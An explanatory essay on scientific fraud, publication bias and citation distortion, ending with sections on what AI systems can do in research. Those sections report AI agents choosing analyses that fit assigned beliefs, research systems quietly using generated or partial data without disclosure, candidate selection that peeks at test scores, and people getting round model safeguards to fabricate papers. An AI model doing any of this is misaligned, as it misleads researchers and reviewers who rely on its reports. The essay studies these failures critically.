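Levy advises people to trust by default "unless and until fraud becomes so pervasive" that trusting does more harm than good. He anticipates the objection that trusting people will attract more fraud, and replies that people automatically become warier as they encounter more deception, just as academics have learned to ignore emails from predatory journals.

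But people can adjust only to the fraud they find out about. Unlike someone who receives a junk email, a reviewer who approves a well-made fabrication will probably never learn that it was fake. Stapel's reviewers didn't find out for years, and journals will probably never retract most paper mill articles. Fraud could therefore become pervasive long before reviewers saw any need to be warier.

Journals can also check papers without suspecting or accusing anyone, for example by asking every author for raw data. Levy could accept this, since he thinks that academic networks already have ways of detecting deception and that people should trust those too.

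### How much fraud is too much

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 submissions, and its reviewers reject 30% of the fabricated papers and accept all the sound ones. The table compares the results when 20 of the submissions are fabricated and when 300 are.

| | 20 fabricated | 300 fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Sound papers accepted | 980 | 700 |
| Fabricated papers stopped | 6 | 90 |
| Fabricated papers accepted | 14 | 210 |
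| Fabricated share of accepted papers | 1.4% | 23% |

The reviewers are equally good in both cases. A reader who believes everything in the journal will be deceived by about 1.4% of its papers in the first case and by nearly a quarter in the second. To bring the share back down to 1.4% when 300 papers are fabricated, the reviewers would have to stop 290 of them, or about 97%.

The calculation can also include Levy's worry about honest authors. Suppose stricter reviewers would stop 60% of fabricated papers but also wrongly reject 10% of sound ones. With 20 fabricated papers, they would stop six more of them but wrongly reject 98 sound papers, which is a very poor trade-off. With 300, they would stop 90 more and wrongly reject 70 sound papers.

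If accepting a fabricated paper does as much harm as losing a sound one, the stricter policy is worthwhile once more than 25% of submissions are fabricated. If it does five times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 6%. The threshold for calling fabrication "pervasive" therefore depends on the stakes, and should be much lower for drug trials than for literary criticism. Carlisle judged that false data had fatally flawed 17% of the later trials submitted to *Anaesthesia*. At that rate, the stricter policy would be worthwhile if accepting such a trial did at least 1.6 times as much harm as losing a sound one. These calculations use invented success rates for reviewers, but the same method would work with real ones.

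### How many positive findings are true

The same arithmetic applies to honest research. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005), the epidemiologist John Ioannidis calculated how often a statistically significant finding is true, based on the probability that the hypothesis was true before anyone tested it, the test's power (its chance of detecting a real effect), and its error rate (its chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist).

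Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. With 80% power, they will correctly get positive results for 80 of the true ones. With a 5% error rate, they will also get positive results for 45 of the 900 false ones. They will have 125 positive findings, of which 80, or 64%, are true. In general:

share of positive findings that are true = (power × prior) ÷ (power × prior + error rate × (1 − prior))

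If the studies are small and have only 20% power, the share of positive findings that are true falls to 31%, because the researchers find just 20 of the true effects and still get 45 false positives.

Ioannidis then added bias, which he defined as anything that leads researchers to report a positive result when a proper analysis would have given a negative one. Selective reporting is the typical example. If bias turns 10% of the negative results in the first example into positive ones, there will be 82 true findings and about 130 false ones, so only 39% of the findings will be true.

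The main criticism is that Ioannidis assumed the prior probabilities and the amount of bias instead of measuring them, and his conclusion depends heavily on both. He estimated that a positive finding from a large exploratory study of disease risks has about a one in five chance of being true, if there is one real relationship for every ten that don't exist. His formula gives that figure only if bias turns about 30% of negative results into positive ones. With no bias, the chance would be 62%. He also estimated that a positive result from a good randomised trial of a treatment with even odds of working is true about 85% of the time. The formula is sound and explains why small studies of unlikely hypotheses are so unreliable, but it can't establish that most published findings are false.

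### How a false claim becomes an accepted fact

A false finding does little harm if everyone ignores it. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* distinguishes publishing a finding from canonising it, or making it part of a field's received wisdom. Its example is the belief that stress causes ulcers.

Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, modelled how a claim gets that far. One version of their model works as follows:

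1. The scientific community starts out undecided, giving a claim a 50% chance of being true.
2. A team tests the claim. The result is positive 80% of the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false.
3. Teams publish every positive result but only some of the negative ones.
4. Readers update their belief after each published result, without allowing for the results they haven't seen.
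5. Testing stops when readers are either 99.9% sure that the claim is true or 99.9% sure that it is false.

Readers think a positive result has an 80% chance of occurring if the claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false, so each one multiplies their odds that the claim is true by 16. They put the chance of a negative result at 20% if the claim is true and 95% if it is false, so each one divides the odds by 4.75. Three positive results in a row turn even odds into 4,096 to 1, which is enough to make the claim an accepted fact.

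If the claim is false and teams publish only 5% of their negative results, 1,000 tests will produce about 50 false positives, all published, and 950 negative results, of which about 48 are published. Readers therefore see roughly one positive result for each negative one. A positive result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 16 and a negative result divides them by 4.75, so each pair multiplies the odds by about 3.4. As the field does more research, it becomes more confident in the false claim.

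In a model by Nissen and colleagues, when tests detected a true claim only 60% of the time, a false claim was likely to become accepted unless negative results were at least 20% as likely as positive ones to be published. In practice, negative results can be less likely than that to be published. Nissen and colleagues cite a study of antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. Companies and researchers had published 37 of the 38 positive trials as positive, but only three of the 24 negative trials as negative, and had presented another five negative trials as positive.

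Demanding stronger evidence doesn't solve the problem, and in some versions of the model it makes things worse. If the average published result moves readers towards a false claim, more results will only move them further towards it. Under a weaker standard, a couple of early negative results might by chance have been enough for readers to reject the claim.

Flexible analysis does even more damage. Readers assume a false-positive rate of 5%, but researchers who try several analyses have a much higher one. At a rate of 25%, some false claims became accepted in the model even when teams published every negative result. Above about 36%, the average published result favours the false claim. Simmons and colleagues got a rate of 60.7% from four ordinary research choices, so a field that worked that way could accept most of the false claims it tested, even if it published every result.

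Negative results may become easier to publish once a claim is famous, because they are then surprising. Nissen and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the number of false claims that became accepted. Their example is the theory in evolutionary biology that animals prefer mates with symmetrical bodies. The first papers all reported strong effects, and negative findings appeared later. Ego depletion had a similar history.

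Nissen and colleagues' model leaves out the possibility that scientists lose interest in a claim before settling it, or notice that it conflicts with other things they know. Nissen and colleagues stress that the model is about small facts that a field settles with a dozen or two studies, and that it doesn't apply to something like human-caused climate change, which rests on far more research and has survived attacks by well-funded opponents.

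### How one claim gained authority

Negative results can also be overlooked after publication if nobody cites them. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced this for a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that beta amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up abnormally in these patients' muscle fibres. Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard Medical School, found 242 papers that discussed the claim and mapped the 675 citations between them.

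Only ten of these papers reported original data that clearly supported or weakened the claim. Four supported it, all from one laboratory, and six weakened or contradicted it. In three of the six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 of the patients and five or fewer in each of the others, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. But the four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to these ten, or about 50 each, compared with about two for each critical paper.

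Greenberg doesn't think authors were simply favouring one laboratory over its rivals, because that laboratory had also written two of the neglected papers. One of those two received no citations from the laboratory itself, which cited other data papers on beta amyloid 104 times.

Reviews then multiplied the effect. Greenberg counted the citation chains linking one supportive paper to another and found that 95% of them ran through four review articles by the same research group. These reviews contained no new data on the question, but later authors cited them as support.

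Some authors also misreported what earlier papers had found. One study had found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as confirmation. Another paper had suggested that the protein deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and later authors cited this as established fact without any new experiment. The order of events was still unsettled in 2015, when *Amyloid deposits and inflammatory infiltrates in sporadic inclusion body myositis* (Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues) argued that inflammation comes before degeneration.

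These citation figures fit Nissen's model surprisingly well. If readers learn about results mainly through citations, a critical paper was about 4% as visible as a supportive one, which is low enough for a false claim to take hold. The comparison is rough, since specialists can search for papers themselves. Greenberg also studied only one claim, which he chose, so his work can't show how common the pattern is. He showed that the field's confidence in the claim depended on ignoring evidence already in print, and that some researchers had used the same selective citations to ask for public funding, but he did not prove the claim false.

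### How rewards for output spread poor methods

Nissen and colleagues took the error rate of research as given. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, asked why a field's methods might get worse even if nobody cheats. They applied Darwin's idea of natural selection to laboratories, which differ in their methods. Some methods produce more publications, and successful scientists pass their methods on to students who start laboratories of their own. If universities hire people for how many papers they have published, methods that produce more papers will spread, whether or not anyone chose them for that reason.

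One model simulated 100 laboratories testing new hypotheses, 10% of which were true. The more effort a laboratory put into avoiding false positives, the fewer studies it could run. Laboratories could publish every positive result on a new hypothesis but no negative ones. After each round, an old laboratory closed and a productive one founded a new laboratory, which copied its founder's methods with occasional small random changes.

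The following table uses their formulas to compare a laboratory at the starting level of effort with one at the minimum, over 1,000 rounds. Both have 80% power.

| | Careful laboratory | Careless laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 625 | 1,000 |
| True positive results | 50 | 80 |
| False positive results | 28 | 600 |
| Papers published | 78 | 680 |
| Share of papers that are false | 36% | 88% |

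In the model, the careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as many papers as the careful one, so its methods spread. Over a million simulated rounds, effort declines and false findings come to dominate the literature.

Smaldino and McElreath then added replication to their model. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing it. Effort still collapsed, and making half of all studies replications only slowed the decline. Careful laboratories could do better on average under these rules, but the average mattered little because the top scorers founded most of the new laboratories, and the highest scores went to careless laboratories that were lucky enough not to be caught.

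*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes an independent attempt to rebuild the model from its written description. Florian Kohrt's version confirmed the main results but exposed a programming error in the original. The simulated laboratories were supposed to evolve to replicate other people's work more or less often, but the program ignored changes in this tendency. In the corrected version, nearly all research became replication for a while, because sloppy replications were easy to publish. Sloppy new research then took over as before. The error had been in the public code for more than six years, and Kohrt and colleagues doubt that reading the code alone would have caught it.

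Some evidence suggests that real science works like this. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was only 24%, and it had not improved over that period despite repeated warnings from statisticians. They also cite a study of evolutionary biologists hired by the French national research agency. Those hired in 2005 had an average of 12.5 publications at the time, and those hired in 2013 had 22. These figures fit the theory but don't prove it, since researchers might also run small studies because they misunderstand statistics or can't afford bigger ones.

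The model is also harsher than real life in that its laboratories succeed only by publishing, while real hiring committees sometimes read the papers. Smaldino and McElreath accept that such reading could protect good methods in some fields. A follow-up, *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, proposes other ways to slow the decline.

### What the models leave out

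Nobody in either model reads a paper closely. Nissen's readers only count positive and negative results, and Smaldino and McElreath's laboratories learn that a finding is wrong only when somebody repeats the study. The models therefore fit claims that readers must take on trust much better than they fit claims that readers can inspect. Heawood, for example, found the error in Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem by examining the proof itself.

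The models also leave out everything that makes one paper more persuasive than another. A positive result counts the same regardless of who reports it or how well they write, whereas the reviewers in Huber's study were far more lenient when the same paper carried a Nobel laureate's name. No one in the models adapts a false result to please its audience, as Schön did when he gave referees the extra data they asked for.

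Nissen and colleagues assume that each test goes wrong independently of the others. Three positive results in a row are then strong evidence, because at a 5% false-positive rate a false claim would produce them only once in 8,000 attempts (0.05³). But real studies can share a flaw, as the reports of N-rays did, and then each new confirmation adds very little evidence.

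## Which of these features AI systems can reproduce at scale

People who got false work past experts tended to use the same few methods. They wrote in the style of the field, reported what readers hoped to find, and supported it with data nobody could trace or with one favourable analysis out of many. Schön and the "grievance studies" authors also revised their papers to satisfy reviewers. Schön benefited from Batlogg's reputation, and paper mills produced more papers than anyone could check. Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained on text that can write and assess prose, code and arguments. Researchers have recently tested how well LLMs can do the same things as the people in these cases. They have measured some of these abilities well but have only indirect evidence about others.

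### Fluent writing

LLMs can imitate the style of almost any academic field. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied the effects in 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). To detect LLM use, the researchers had an LLM rewrite abstracts from before 2023, noted how its word choice differed from the originals, and looked for the same differences in later abstracts.

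They scored writing as more complex if it had longer sentences and words. As a rough measure of quality, they recorded whether a journal or conference had published each preprint by June 2024. Among preprints with no sign of AI help, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published, but among AI-assisted preprints, they were less likely to be. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted to the 2024 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

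Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-written prose often disguises weak research. Their evidence doesn't quite support this, because they measure quality by publication, which editors and reviewers decide. If reviewers rejected the elaborate AI-assisted papers more often, then the prose hid little from them, or perhaps they recognised the style and penalised it. Preprints posted in early 2024 also had only a few months to reach a journal. The study does show that sophisticated writing is no longer a useful sign of good work, which matters to a reviewer with only three hours.

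When LLMs imitate the form of a field's papers, they also imitate the reference lists, and they sometimes invent the references. ACL (2026), a leading conference in computational linguistics, found that over 100 of the papers it had already accepted cited literature that does not exist. Reviewers had caught many other such papers. A reader can look up a reference in a minute without trusting anyone, so the reviewers who missed these probably didn't check.

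### More papers than reviewers can check

Researchers also posted more preprints once they began using LLMs. Kusumegi and colleagues compared them with similar researchers who showed no sign of AI use, and estimated increases of 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. Increases by group ranged from 23.7%, for researchers on arXiv with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, to 89.3%, for researchers on bioRxiv with Asian names at Asian institutions. People writing in a second language had the most to gain, so some of the growth is probably honest work that used to take longer to write up.

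LLMs may not have caused all of the increase in output. The study dated each researcher's adoption of LLMs from their first flagged abstract, and researchers in a productive period have more abstracts that could be flagged. On the other hand, the data end in June 2024, before AI systems could carry out research as well as write about it.

Many of the new papers are of little value. Investigators have documented a surge of formulaic papers drawn from public health datasets such as NHANES, a US survey that combines questions about diet and habits with medical tests. A typical paper reports a link between one condition and one possible cause. If researchers tested 100 conditions against 100 possible causes and no link was real, about 500 of the 10,000 pairs would be statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. An LLM can write up each as a separate paper, and because the data are genuine,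 a reviewer who asks to see them will find nothing wrong.

AI systems can now produce whole papers with little human help. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that generates a research idea, writes the code, runs the experiments and writes the manuscript. One manuscript passed the first round of peer review for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference, though workshops are easier to get into than the main conferences. Scientific American reports that the system produced a passable paper in 15 hours for about $140. An outside specialist told the magazine that the approach had no real novelty.

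The time needed to review papers has not fallen in line with the cost of producing them. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026 and 76,139 reviews of them. That is 2.7 times as many submissions as two years earlier, with about the same number of reviews per paper (3.9). At three hours a review, the median in the study of three journals, the reviews would have taken about 228,000 hours, or more than 100 people working full time for a year. That is about 12 hours for each paper, even one that costs its author $140 to produce. AI writing explains only part of the increase in submissions, because machine learning has also grown quickly for other reasons.

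Liu and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how this could damage a field permanently. Authors choose between research designed to get accepted and more exploratory research, while reviewers choose between careful checking and a quick look for superficial signs of merit. If a share *y* of reviews are superficial, an author gains α + β*y* by writing for acceptance instead of exploring. If α is −1 and β is 2, writing for acceptance benefits the author only when more than half of reviews are superficial. If AI makes such papers easier to produce and raises α to −0.6, that threshold falls to 30%.

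Reviewers face a similar choice, because they have more reason to skim when more authors flood them with papers. Under some conditions the field therefore has two stable states, one in which most people explore and check carefully and another in which most do neither. A field can stay in the second state even if everyone would prefer the first, since nobody gains by changing alone. The numbers here are invented, and Liu and colleagues did not estimate the real ones. They present the model as a warning about a possible mechanism, not a forecast for any conference.

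### Many analyses and the one that fits

Selective reporting used to take some work because a person had to run every analysis. AI agents, LLMs that can write and run code over many steps, make it much easier. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), Miao, Pritchard and Zou gave agents real datasets and four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state and whether coffee is good for health. Half the agents received a short paragraph stating one prior belief, and the other half received one stating the opposite. The researchers told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and never asked for a particular result.

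Each AI agent tried ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. The agents' findings tended to match their assigned beliefs on all four questions. On immigration, the average gap between the two sides' findings was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same data. When the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection to welfare attitudes, the gap shrank but did not disappear.

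In the agents' logs, the two sides got nearly identical results in the first round, then diverged as they decided what to try next. In one case, two agents found the same small negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The agent with anti-immigration views accepted it as the answer. The other decided that differences between countries had distorted the result and adjusted for them, which was also reasonable. In the end, both sides tended to report a model that fit their beliefs better than their average model did.

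The AI agents reached opposite conclusions in reports that mostly passed review. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. Another AI system judged that 137 of the 160 reports (86%) had no major methodological error. People with PhD-level training in statistics reviewed 40 of the analyses, three to each, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them (78%). These reviewers read summaries about as detailed as the methods in a published paper and did not know that AI had done the work. Miao and colleagues take the pass rates as evidence that the analyses were sound. But some analyses may have contained errors that the reviewers missed, since reviewers usually miss errors planted to test them, and the three human reviewers often disagreed.

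A second experiment with the same immigration data had a different result. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran two agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each. Giving them an anti-immigration belief changed their choice of methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions. This may be because they could report many models, while Miao's agents had to pick one of 100. The two teams also used different versions of the underlying LLMs.

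When Alizadeh and colleagues explicitly told Claude Code to look for results supporting the hypothesis, it reported support in 90% of runs, up from 10%. Its estimates hardly changed. The increase came mainly because it stopped applying a stated rule for what would count as support. A careful reader could catch this, because the report includes the estimates and they do not justify the conclusion. The selection in Miao's experiment is much harder to catch, because the report omits the other 99 models.

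Miao and colleagues also summarise two earlier studies in which agents inflated their estimates when researchers explicitly pressed them to, but changed them only modestly after milder hints. LLMs therefore seem to resist some requests for a convenient answer, though not reliably. They also make unintended mistakes. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often ran a statistical test correctly but drew the wrong conclusion because of a subtle reasoning error. Training on problems with known answers made them substantially more reliable.

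LLMs have also given human researchers new choices to exploit. Many social scientists now use an LLM to label thousands of texts, for example as hostile or friendly, and then run statistics on the labels. Different models and prompts produce different labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports that a researcher can make almost anything look statistically significant by choosing among models and prompts, even using only the best models. This is harder to do when researchers register every model and prompt in advance and report the results from all of them.

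*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that traditional preregistration is not enough, because a researcher could secretly try out an existing LLM before registering the plan. It proposes committing to an analysis with the next model instead, since nobody can try out a model before it is released.

Running many analyses with AI can also help readers assess a published result. Miao, Pritchard and Zou propose having agents run many plausible analyses of a dataset, then calculating the share that would give a result at least as extreme as the published one, which they call the m-value. When they applied it to the human immigration study, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5%, nearly three times as many as if the teams had picked plausible analyses at random. The m-value depends on the agents trying the same range of analyses that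 competent people would, which is hard to confirm.

### Data with no source

AI systems sometimes replace real data with invented data without being asked. In *The more you automate, the less you see* (2026), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on the artificial problem of working out a hidden rule that sorted sequences of coloured shapes into two groups. The researchers secretly made 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data wrong, so a program that knew the rule should have scored only about 80% or 70%.

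The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97% or more in four of its 20 runs without looking at the answers, according to the results in Luo and colleagues' 2025 preprint. But in these four runs and one other, it had used only part of the data it was given or had generated new data, and the finished papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory also used partial or generated data in two runs and disclosed it in neither paper. In one of those runs, it logged faster training as the reason. The systems may not have aimed to deceive anyone, but the papers would mislead a reader as badly as Stapel's did.

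Liu and colleagues cite an independent evaluation of the first version of The AI Scientist, in which four of seven finished manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. In a later benchmark that put AI systems in situations where finishing the task conflicted with research integrity, 34.2% of 231 runs failed or produced flawed work. The designers built those situations to provoke failures, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower.

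It is less clear how much AI helps people fabricate data. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a test of how LLMs respond to five classes of request, from naive curiosity to deliberate misconduct. Matt Spick, a biomedical scientist at the University of Surrey who has studied the surge in low-quality papers, concluded from the results that people can easily get round the models' safeguards. But a model that agrees to help may still produce data that an expert would recognise as fake. Carlisle caught fabricated trials because their authors had copied blocks of patients, and Schön reused his own curves. AI would probably help fabricators avoid such clumsy mistakes, but this is an inference, because none of these studies gave AI-made patient records to an investigator like Carlisle.

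### What the work records reveal

Luo and colleagues also found selective reporting built into both systems. Machine learning researchers train a program on some of their data and test it on the rest. The test is fair only if they don't use the test results to choose which program to report. Both systems broke this rule because the component that picked the best experiment had access to the test scores.

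To measure the effect, the researchers gave each system sets of five candidate experiments, ranked by how well they had done before the final test. They then reversed the test scores, so that the weakest candidate appeared to do best. The table shows how often each system picked each candidate.

| Rank before the test | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed scores |
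|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 never chose the weakest candidate when it saw the original test scores, but chose it almost half the time when the scores were changed to make it look good. Developers could easily fix this flaw by hiding the test scores from the component that chooses candidates, but someone who read only the finished paper could not know about it.

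Luo and colleagues then tested whether an LLM auditor could detect such flaws in examples of AI-run research, half of which were flawed. The auditor was right 53.7% of the time when it saw only the manuscript, barely better than guessing. Its accuracy rose to 81.5% when it also had the code and the logs of everything the research system had done.

The auditor had an easier task than a journal would. Its instructions described the flaws to look for, and the researchers had planted some of them. Flawed papers may also be much rarer in practice. If 100 out of 1,000 papers were flawed and the auditor was equally likely to misjudge good and bad papers, it would catch about 82 of the flawed ones and wrongly flag about 167 of the others. No human reviewers took part. Experts might do better than 53.7% from the manuscript alone, but they also couldn't see an experiment that had been left out of it.

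Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require the full logs of any research that AI carries out. These logs could make AI-run research easier to audit than human research, because an agent can record every analysis it tries, while a person who tries 20 analyses may record only one. A dishonest author could still edit the logs, or run the system several times and submit only the best run, so the requirement would work best if someone other than the author kept the logs.

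### Answering reviewers

An LLM can revise a paper in minutes, and an agent can run most extra analyses almost as quickly. This helps honest authors, but it also lets anyone respond to referees as fast as Schön did, so a quick and complete reply is weak evidence that the original work was real.

Researchers have measured the effect of revision mainly on AI reviewers, which matter because people already use LLMs to write reviews. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that LLMs had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences. Wang, Liu and colleagues also tested two AI referees on real conference submissions and found that both marked down cautious writing and gave way to confident replies that contained no new evidence. Liu and colleagues cite another study in which changing a paper's rhetoric,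 but not its reported content, changed the scores that AI reviewers gave it. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that AI reviewers gave entirely fabricated papers scores high enough for acceptance, sometimes after raising doubts about the papers' integrity.

Human reviewers may be harder to persuade. The "grievance studies" hoax fooled several of them, but only after months of study and many rejections. An LLM has already been trained on much of a field's literature and could probably go through the same process faster, but these experiments did not test that.

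### AI as a checker

AI is most useful for checking work when the evidence is available but people lack the time to go through it. Software can already compare images across thousands of papers and recalculate reported statistics. A program that recalculated Stapel's statistics could have flagged the impossible ones before any reviewer read his papers.

Agents can also repeat a published analysis. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on 221 tasks from 54 papers, giving them the original data and code. It concludes that agents are beginning to carry out established analyses reliably, though it did not test whether they could choose the right method themselves.

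Alizadeh and colleagues found that success depended heavily on how much the original researchers disclosed. They asked the same two agents to reproduce 72 results from a well-known immigration paper. With the original code, the agents matched the published numbers exactly, which exposed a misprint that gave one result two significance stars instead of one. With only a description of the methods, Claude Code got the direction and significance right for 69% of the results and Codex for 78%, but they almost never matched the exact numbers. The paper had left out several choices, such as how to treat people who did not state their income. Better agents would not solve this problem, and they can do even less about the many papers published without data.

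AI reviewers have done worse at judging arguments. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2026), Dycke and Gurevych altered papers so that the results, interpretations and claims no longer matched. This made no significant difference to the reviews that several AI systems wrote. Most of the human reviewers in Baxt's test were also poor at judging arguments. LLMs have improved quickly, so newer ones may do better. Until someone repeats the test on them, editors shouldn't assume that an AI reviewer has followed the argument.

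### Proofs that nobody has to trust

Mathematics gives the best example of AI work that readers can accept without trusting its author. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is intractably hard to find approximate solutions even slightly better than those the standard methods find. On 23 November, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. This conjecture concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers in the same way as the determinant but without any minus signs. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that all three proofs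 came with versions written for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

The proof checker Lean would have rejected a proof with a mistake like Kempe's or Voevodsky's, however fluent or eminent its author. People still need to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. For VP ≠ VNP, that means reading the definitions of the permanent and of a calculation, which is far less work than following the proof.

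Formal proofs also avoid the problem of volume. Lean checks proofs using computer time instead of reviewers' time, so mathematicians can check a hundred AI-written proofs almost as easily as one if the AI writes them in Lean's language. Mathematicians still have to decide which theorems are worth reading about.

Proof checkers such as Lean can't verify claims that readers must take on trust. Lean could check every calculation in a fabricated clinical trial, but not whether the patients existed.

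### Reputation, laboratories and colleagues

AI does not by itself give an author a reputation. Wang and colleagues found that AI referees favoured papers from prestigious institutions, as human reviewers favoured a Nobel laureate's name, so a reputation still helps to get a paper accepted. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors and reviewers may rely more on authors' pedigrees and institutions as good writing loses its value as a signal. That would be unfair to honest newcomers, including the researchers writing in a second language who gained most from LLMs, and would protect poorly against fraud, since Stapel was a dean and Schön worked at Bell Labs.

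An LLM can write a paper like Schön's or the MIT preprint, but it can't supply a laboratory or a career, or spend years earning the confidence of colleagues who will vouch for the work. Batlogg vouched for Schön's experiments, and two eminent economists vouched for the MIT preprint.

These limits matter less in some fields than in others. Readers don't expect a laboratory behind a paper that analyses a public health survey or tests a new machine learning method, and an unknown author can submit one from anywhere. AI can most easily add to the volume of unreliable work in these fields, where the surge of formulaic papers has already appeared. In laboratory science and clinical research, an unknown author using an LLM would have to explain more about how the work was done.

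An established researcher who decided to cheat would have fewer difficulties, because he would already have a position and trusting colleagues and would need AI only for the data and the writing. Paper mills have similar advantages, since they already sell authorship to real academics and some have links with editors. No one has measured either kind of fraud separately, so its growth through AI remains a guess. Both would still be vulnerable to the checks that would have caught Schön and Surgisphere, such as visiting the laboratory or telephoning the hospitals that supposedly treated the patients.
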